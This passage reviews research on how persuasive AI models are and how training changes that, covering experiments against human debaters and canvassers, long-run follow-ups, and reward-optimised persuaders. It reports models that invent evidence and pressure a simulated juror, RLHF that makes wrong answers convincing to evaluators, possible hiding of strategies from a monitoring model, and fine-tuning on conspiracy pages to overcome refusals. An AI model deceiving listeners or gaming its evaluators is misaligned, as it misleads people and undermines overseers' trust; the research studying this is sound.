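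The human persuaders were no more persuasive when they relied more on other methods than on facts. They reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening in 71 percent of their conversations, and the models were 6.0 points more persuasive than the humans in those conversations.

Assistants from different companies differed in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four developers on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Claude Opus 4.6 was also consistently the best model in the experiments with experts. The companies disclose too little about pretraining and post-training for either study to trace these differences to one or the other.

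### Coaching the debaters

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them talk with the model that had beaten them and read its prompt. They could also see how much each of their own conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the model would have written in their place at any point.

The debaters then argued the same issues again. They wrote about 10 more words per message than before and made 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase that implies a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6. They had learned to argue somewhat more like the model, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is not statistically significant.

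Their effect of 9.7 points was still the largest of any human group, and the models led them by 4.1 points. The comparable lead over the uncoached debaters, measured within the first experiment alone, was 6.0 points. (The lead of 4.6 points in the table comes from an analysis that pools three experiments.)

### Limiting the models' length and speed

Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply that long would have taken more than eight minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the models' lead was explained by throughput, their term for the rate at which a persuader produces text.

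In some of the second experiment's conversations, they held the models to the debaters' typical length and speed. Adding a delay was simple, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day, using the formula

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40 percent of the sample. The next target is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The limited models ended up averaging 55 words per message, with a delay of 92 seconds.

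The limited models were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). They were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited models, and made about 12 claims per conversation compared with about 37.

Participants' ratings fit the idea that the lost information mattered. On a 100-point scale, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned both fell by almost 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7. The limited models also seemed more human, so sounding like a machine can't explain why they became less persuasive.

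Because the experiment changed length and delay together, it can't show how much each contributed. The chat rules also limited the human persuaders. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for an answer. A real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs and so send more text in less time, which would close some of the gap. The models' lead over a well-equipped professional may therefore be smaller than the lead measured here.

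### What the number of claims explains

Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit was about as good among the human groups alone, which suggests that making more claims helps any persuader. When the researchers analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion, so the models were not more persuasive just because they wrote more.

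Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 5 to 10 claims counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The throughput test supports this choice. At the 0.30 points per claim estimated in 2025, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the models' persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2. Extra claims seem to add less when a conversation already contains many.

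After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between the unlimited models and the human persuaders, which suggests that the number of claims could explain most of the models' lead. But the limited models don't fit this explanation well. They made about 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters about 4.6, in messages of nearly the same length, yet the two groups were equally persuasive. When the researchers included the limited models in the analysis, the estimate shifted to 1.4 points in favour of the human persuaders at an equal number of claims, just short of statistical significance. Each claim the debaters made was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose better claims or explained them more fully.

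Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Hackenburg and colleagues write that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

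They tested Liu and colleagues' proposed explanation that models persuade by sounding more certain. The models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but also hedged less, and adjusting for this language did not reduce the models' lead.

The results on accuracy are less reassuring than those from 2025. Inaccurate claims had almost no association with persuasion in the earlier study, but in this one they were about as persuasive as accurate claims. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was also almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Neither study assigned true and false claims at random, so the disagreement is unresolved. If the newer result is right, listeners do little to check a model that makes things up, and its accuracy depends on how developers train and prompt it.

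### How much of this is skill

The models beat the experts mainly through volume, which doesn't take much skill in the usual sense. Pretraining supplies most of the facts a model can recall, and computers let it produce them quickly. But post-training also affects volume, as the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o showed.

The tie with the coached debaters is better evidence of skill. With messages of about 55 words, the models had to choose what to include and respond to the other person's objections. They did this as well as people with years of competitive debating experience who had picked the issues, researched them for hours and studied the models' methods. Greater recall did not put the models ahead at that length, even though they made more than twice as many claims in about the same number of words.

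All of these assistants had been through their developers' general post-training, so the experiments cannot show which stage of training produced the skill. A more direct test would apply the same limits to two versions of one pretrained model, one with light chat tuning and one with the developer's full post-training. If both versions were equally persuasive, most of the skill would probably come from pretraining.

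### Donations to charity

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment tested whether people would give up money, not just change an opinion on a survey. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after the conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

For this task, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a different kind of prompt, which told it to focus on what an individual donation achieves. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act than at changing their opinions.

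Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude led by 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) because the share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average.

The result shows that an assistant can affect what people do as well as what they say they think. But the stakes were low, since participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. The canvassers were also limited to text, and Claude had a strategy that the researchers had selected from earlier experiments. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. It is hard to tell from these ratings which technique worked, because people who were persuaded may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

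### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same positions again, a median of ten months after their conversation.

| | Immediately after | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

About a seventh of the models' original effect remained, which was small but statistically significant (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Most of the change therefore seems to fade within months, though the two studies used different models and issues.

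Politeness and careless answers don't easily explain a lasting effect, so the follow-up strengthens the case that some people really changed their minds. The practical difference between a model and a human expert also shrank, from 5.6 points immediately after the conversation to 1.5 points at the follow-up.

About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1 and decided again how much to donate. Neither those who had talked with Claude nor those who had talked with a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

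### Persuasion outside paid experiments

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk and were paid. Political scientists distinguish between receiving a message and accepting it, and a paid experiment ensures that participants receive it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the estimated cost per persuaded voter was $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. Generating the text costs almost nothing, so most of that money is spent on getting people's attention. Simon expects the difficulty of getting attention to limit the influence of persuasive models for the foreseeable future.

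An experiment with longer and more natural use found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

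Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

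The open conversations persuaded people about as much as earlier experiments would predict, so the small covert effect does not mean that the models lacked skill. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to argue, and it has to argue gently to stay unnoticed. The experiment covered one economic policy, and the result could differ for a subject that people often discuss with chatbots, such as their health.

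Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if models were as persuasive in ordinary life as they are in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. His best evidence comes from campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 US midterms. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved by 13 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points. But CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them, so the reply rate is better evidence about reach than about persuasion.

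Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, which totaled at least $187 million, and that Democrats then beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because an advertisement is a one-way message even when AI produces it, and a party can do badly for many reasons even if its advertising helps.

Foreign influence operations have had little success either. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on such operations, in which none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Since these operations mostly failed to find an audience, we can learn little from them about what would have happened if people had engaged in conversation. Newer models are more persuasive than those available when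 OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, but better arguments don't help an account that has no readers.

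## 2024 to 2026: Changing a model's weights to make it persuade

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the assistants that beat the debaters were not trained to persuade. In the 2025 study, fine-tuning on successful conversations had no clear effect. A reward model did help, but it left the persuading model's weights unchanged. Other teams have changed a model's weights to make it persuade or do something similar. Their results depend heavily on whether the training rewards resemblance to successful text, people's approval or a change in a listener's belief.

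### Learning from popular tweets

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, used likes on Twitter as a measure of persuasiveness. They collected 180 million tweets from company accounts and found 1.57 million pairs in which one account had posted similar content within 45 days but received very different numbers of likes. Because the account is the same and the dates are close, the wording or the picture should explain much of the difference in likes.

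The team fine-tuned Vicuna-1.5, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, on three tasks: predicting a tweet's likes, writing a tweet to earn a given number of likes, and rewriting the less popular tweet of a pair as the more popular one. For one version, they also had Vicuna explain why the more popular tweet had done better, and added 30,000 examples with these explanations to the training data.

Training made the model much better at recognising popular tweets. Given a new pair of tweets, the best trained version picked the more popular one 80.9 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for GPT-4o with ten examples in its prompt. Vicuna without this training did no better than chance.

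Singh and colleagues used another language model to judge the rewritten tweets, then converted its judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means a 64 percent chance of winning a comparison.

| Writer | Average Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Companies (the more popular tweet of each pair) | 1357 |
| Vicuna 13B, trained with explanations | 1299 |
| GPT-4o | 1251 |
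| GPT-4 | 1213 |
| Companies (the less popular tweet of each pair) | 979 |
| Vicuna 13B, untreated | 877 |

By these ratings, the trained model would beat GPT-4 about 62 percent of the time and the original Vicuna about 92 percent of the time. But the original Vicuna scored lower than the tweets it was supposed to improve, so much of the gain from training may have come from learning to write a normal company tweet. Similarly, much of the larger models' advantage in 2024 may have come from completing the task reliably.

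The judge may also favor the winning model, because Singh and colleagues trained it on the same kind of data as that model, including the test data. Likes may not reflect persuasion either, since a tweet can get them from people who already admire the company. The team used human data from Anthropic's 2024 comparison only to test whether models could predict how readers had reacted to arguments by people and other models. Their results show that a small model can learn to write what such a judge scores highly, but this is weak evidence that it can change anyone's mind.

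### Conspiracy pages, then persuasive arguments

Dalmiere and colleagues measured changes in human attitudes by having 835 Americans each read ten texts on questions such as whether to keep the penny in circulation and whether to add justices to the Supreme Court. Participants rated their agreement just before and just after each text. The researchers randomly assigned each person neutral texts, texts by GPT-4, or texts by one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All the models tailored their texts to the reader's age, politics, values and other details.

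The three versions came from successive stages of training. The team started with a copy of Llama that another developer had modified to refuse less, but it still refused when they told it to be more persuasive. In the first stage, they fine-tuned it on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, which overcame the refusals. In the second, they fine-tuned it on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 comparison. In the third, they used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model.

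Each IPO training pair consists of a claim x, a winning argument w and a losing argument l. The training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

( log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

where π is the probability the model now gives to an argument and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the winning argument has become, and the second does the same for the losing one. Training pushes the gap between them towards the target 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.5, one of the values the researchers tried, the target is 1, which means that the odds of the winner over the loser should rise by a factor of about 2.7. Once the gap reaches the target, the pair no longer pushes the weights in either direction.

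| Texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after conspiracy and persuasion training | 0.178 |
| Llama after both and IPO | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Dalmiere and colleagues report these differences as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by how much individual scores vary. Persuasion training added 0.30 compared with conspiracy training alone (p = .006), and IPO added 0.03. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than neutral text (−0.01). These values look larger than they would for a single topic because each person's score is an average over ten topics, which reduces the variation.

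The IPO result is a weak test of preference optimisation. The winning and losing arguments came from data that the model had already imitated in the previous stage. The researchers chose them by how far individual readers had moved, with a gap of more than two points on a seven-point scale. A gap that large probably reflects differences between the two readers more than between the two arguments. The experiment was also imprecise. Given the reported group sizes and standard deviations, the true effect of IPO could be between about −0.05 and +0.06, and the upper end is not far below the 0.076 that persuasion training added.

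The GPT-4 result is harder to believe because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o moved opinion in much larger experiments, and here GPT-4 had both a persuasive prompt and personal information about the reader. Something in this set-up, perhaps the prompt or the choice of topics, seems to have suppressed its effect. The result is therefore poor evidence that a tuned 8-billion-parameter model persuades better than GPT-4 in general.

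### Why imitation helped here but not in 2025

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. If the agreement scale ran from 1 to 5, like the one Dalmiere and colleagues used for political orientation, then persuasion training added about 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.2. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.8 points from fine-tuning on successful conversations, which is within that interval. The newer comparison included 339 readers, and statistically significant results from samples that small often overstate the true effect.

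If the difference is real, the starting model is its most likely cause. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their persuasion-trained model with an earlier version that had learned to imitate conspiracy websites from pages cut off after 1,800 characters. No participants read texts from Llama as it was before the conspiracy training. That training may have damaged the model's ability to write a clear argument, and the persuasion training may then have repaired it. The prompt also instructed the model to be "helpful, truthful and honest" in the conspiracy stage and more persuasive in the persuasion stage, so the model may partly have learned to follow the second instruction. The Llama models in the 2025 study already had ordinary chat tuning, so they had less to gain.

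The training data and the type of test probably mattered too. Anthropic's arguments were complete short essays, and Dalmiere and colleagues tested their models on similar texts. In 2025 the models had to learn from transcripts how to respond to whatever a listener might say, which is harder to copy.

Readers' starting opinions also affected the gain. Persuasion training added 0.146 among people who began with low agreement, 0.075 in the middle and 0.019 among people who already agreed and had little room to move. A sample with more opponents would therefore show a larger benefit. That probably doesn't explain the disagreement between the studies, because both included a mixture of opponents and supporters. (The corresponding figures for IPO and GPT-4 contradict the paper's own group averages. They would fit if someone had swapped the two labels, so they are best ignored.)

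An experiment could directly test the most important of these explanations by including the original Llama and training it on the same arguments without the conspiracy stage.

### Rewarding human approval

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how ordinary RLHF affects human raters. Besides training on the reading questions described earlier, they trained a model to write computer programs. For the reading questions, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because human evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

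| Task and reward | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly, and they did not become careless. They spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF model (558 seconds) than on programs from the earlier model (540 seconds).

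The model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One argument included made-up statistics that led an evaluator to agree confidently with a wrong answer.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the earlier paper's training code. The passages in the reading task average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482. In their check, GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. The model therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly,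 the reward model couldn't check its answers, and the model could get more reward only by making its answers sound correct.

A rerun of the version with the general reward model used the newer Llama 3.1, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 percent, the level of guessing. With the newer model but passages shortened again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it did not fall as reward rose, which had been the warning sign in the original run. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it probably does not explain everything about the original result.

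Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software often truncates text, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who lack time to check a long document. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, because a competent developer would let the model read the document it is answering questions about. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human measurements, and their critique does not undermine the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. Wen and colleagues had in effect trained a model to be plausible without regard to truth, which is close to training it to persuade. The model learned this skill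 from an automatic reward, and it worked on real people.

*Machine Bullshit*, which reported a similar trade-off, measured the language in a model's replies and not whether anyone believed it.

### Rewarding a juror's change of belief

In October 2026, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Wei, Desai and colleagues, tested the effect of rewarding a model for the change in a listener's belief. The researchers turned 1,221 trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. A small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and got a fixed list of evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror. The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror gave its probability of convicting, from 0 to 1. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

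The reward for a game is

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format score

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting and μ₃ is its probability after the third argument. The format score encourages the model to lay out its reasoning and claims correctly. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the claims are true.

The researchers trained the prosecutors with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task:

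advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four attempts to convict the same defendant earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so their advantages are −1.1, −0.2, −0.2 and +1.6. Training makes the words of the last attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. Because all the attempts in a group use the same evidence, none gets extra credit for an easy case. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model's weights.

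Like best-of-k selection, GRPO can only favour responses the model has already generated, but it also updates the model after each round, so the next responses come from a slightly different model. Over many rounds, these small changes can produce behaviour that the original model would hardly ever have shown.

Over 100 training steps, the average shift in a stubborn juror's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The juror starts at 0.1, so the largest possible shift is 0.9. After training, both models left the juror about 96 percent certain of convicting, on average.

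Fabrication also rose. Against the stubborn juror, the models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. In one example, from an 1804 murder trial that followed weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith, a model invented the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. By the end of training, nearly every game with a stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73 percent of games after training with a neutral one. The models also fabricated more in two games they had never trained on, in which they had to interest a buyer in a house or give nutrition advice.

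### What the training amplified

Wei and colleagues sorted the models' behaviour into 42 strategies, 11 of which they considered misaligned. Training increased three of these the most: inventing evidence, misrepresenting the evidence on the list, and "belief coercion", which means pressing the juror to change its mind with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

To find out why, they analysed 8,800 games the two models had played under various prompts. The same three strategies were among those most closely associated with a conviction, even after the researchers allowed for differences between cases and prompts. Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with success, but the reward did not favour honest strategies over dishonest ones.

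The models had invented claims before training, so each invention counts as elicitation in Li and Liu's terms. It is less clear whether a whole game after training does. If the model's inventions before training were spread randomly and averaged one per game, only about 1 game in 1,700 would contain six or more. Inventions probably cluster in certain games, which would make such games less rare, but training still seems to have made an unusual extreme typical.

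Some of the fabrications were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. The researchers took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether the claims were true. Models from later in training accepted the same fabrications as true more often. Models also did worse when asked in the middle of the game than when asked separately. Optimising for persuasion seems to have damaged the models' ability to tell what the evidence showed.

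Warnings had little lasting effect. Before RL, a prompt explaining which strategies were unacceptable reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6 percent for the 4B model and 14 percent for the 8B model. Fine-tuning on honest demonstrations helped more. But once training rewarded only the juror's belief, the models soon returned to misaligned strategies, even when their written reasoning listed those strategies as forbidden. Teaching a model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at detecting them but hardly changed how it argued.

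Penalizing misaligned strategies worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one, which is a third of the largest belief shift possible with a stubborn juror. After 200 steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by 57 percent for the 4B model and 55 percent for the 8B model. The juror's belief shift still grew, but by only 27 and 26 percent, compared with 76 and 132 percent without a penalty. Combining the penalty with honest demonstrations by GPT-5.4-mini gave the best results, cutting misaligned strategies by 72 and 61 percent and raising the belief shift by 31 and 49 percent.

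The penalties reduced coercion more than they reduced distortion of the facts. Their measured effects may also be overstated, because the same model identified misaligned strategies during training and counted them in the results. A prosecutor could have learned to hide some of its strategies from that model. Checking this would require human fact-checkers, or at least a different model.

### Rewarding each turn of a conversation

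A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the model's messages helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tried to solve this by measuring the listener's belief after every turn. (This is a different team from the one that ran the quiz experiment.) The persuader was Qwen3-4B, and the listener was Qwen3-14B, playing characters with hidden reasons for resisting advice about health, money, work, education or relationships.

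After each turn, their software makes a temporary copy of the listener's side of the conversation and asks it three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. The software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the listener, subtracts one from the other and averages the three results. This gives a belief score B between −1 and 1, and each turn earns

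turn reward = (B after the turn − B before the turn) / 2

If the score goes from −0.8 to −0.2 and then to 0.4, each turn earns 0.3. The total depends only on the first and last scores, but the model now receives credit on the turn when the listener's view changed. The team added these rewards to a larger one for the final outcome, from +3 for acceptance to −3 for rejection, and to a second model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

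The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version without turn rewards and 25.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model with only a prompt. The improvement came mostly from conversations that would otherwise have ended undecided. The trained model was rejected at least as often as most of the other persuaders.

The turn rewards helped only at a moderate weight. When Liu and colleagues doubled their weight, full acceptance fell to 30.0 percent. When they removed the outcome reward, full acceptance fell to 19.2 percent, because the model made the listener more receptive without getting the listener to commit. With no turn rewards, a growing share of groups had identical outcomes, which gave GRPO no training signal.

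The trained model opened about 80 percent of its conversations with questions about the listener's concerns, then proposed concrete plans and asked for a decision. The untrained model also asked questions but offered far fewer specific plans. In 2025, by contrast, prompting models to listen first made them less persuasive to people. The researchers had written the characters to resist pressure and repetition and to agree only when their concerns had been met, so the model may have learned the rules of the simulation more than a general lesson about persuasion. With two unfamiliar models as listeners, the trained model won 75 percent acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 percent from Claude Haiku 4.5, but both were playing characters built on the same rules.

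### From simulated listeners to people

Simulated listeners are common in this research. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), for instance, used Llama 3.1 8B as the listener in all its experiments. But people might react very differently to the same arguments.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change a belief with its actual effect on human readers. No model agreed more than slightly with the human results. The models gave too much weight to relevance to the topic and signs of credibility, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. If the simulated juror had the same bias, it would have rewarded authoritative-sounding evidence more than a person would, which may be one reason the prosecutors invented so much of it. Telling a juror to "update your belief" may also work better on a model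 that has to report a number than on a person.

One experiment did use people to test the results of simulated training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had GPT-4o-mini play 20 customers who chose between two sales pitches for a product. They fine-tuned two models of about 8 billion parameters each on the pitches that most customers preferred. In the most successful version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

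Simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to those from the same model without that training in about 56 percent of comparisons. El and Zou also showed pairs of descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's 56 percent of the time (520 of 925 choices). In this case the gain carried over almost completely from simulated customers to people, but it was small, and people only said which description would make them more likely to buy.

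El and Zou also report more deception after training models for approval, though some of their percentages make the change sound larger than it was. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14 percent, but only from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. False information in social media posts nearly tripled for the other model, Qwen3-8B, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, but fell for Llama from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

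Human conversations can also supply the training data. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) started from existing dialogues about charitable giving and mental health support. A language model read each dialogue, found places where the persuader could have done better and suggested different replies. A second model then wrote how the conversation might have continued, and the researchers applied RL to the old and new dialogues together. They had to tune the second model on real dialogues first, because many language models were too agreeable when they played the human.

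Hong and colleagues argue that a model trained only by imitation will repeat a success only occasionally, while RL can combine good moves from several conversations. In a study with real users, their model did much better than earlier dialogue systems. This supports using RL to train models to persuade people, but the tasks were fundraising and counselling, and the rewritten dialogues used in training may have contributed as much as the RL did.

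The largest test on real people comes from Facebook advertising. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The Meta researchers collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which would get more clicks. They then used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had already learned to imitate good advertisements. They had to penalize length because the model otherwise tended to write too much.

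For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from the model trained only by imitation. Those with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 percent higher in relative terms (p = 0.03). Jiang and colleagues measured the combined effect of the suggestions and how advertisers used them, since advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and those with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their advertisements. This is good evidence that RL on human reactions can add something that imitation does not. But people can click on an advertisement out of curiosity, without changing their minds about anything.
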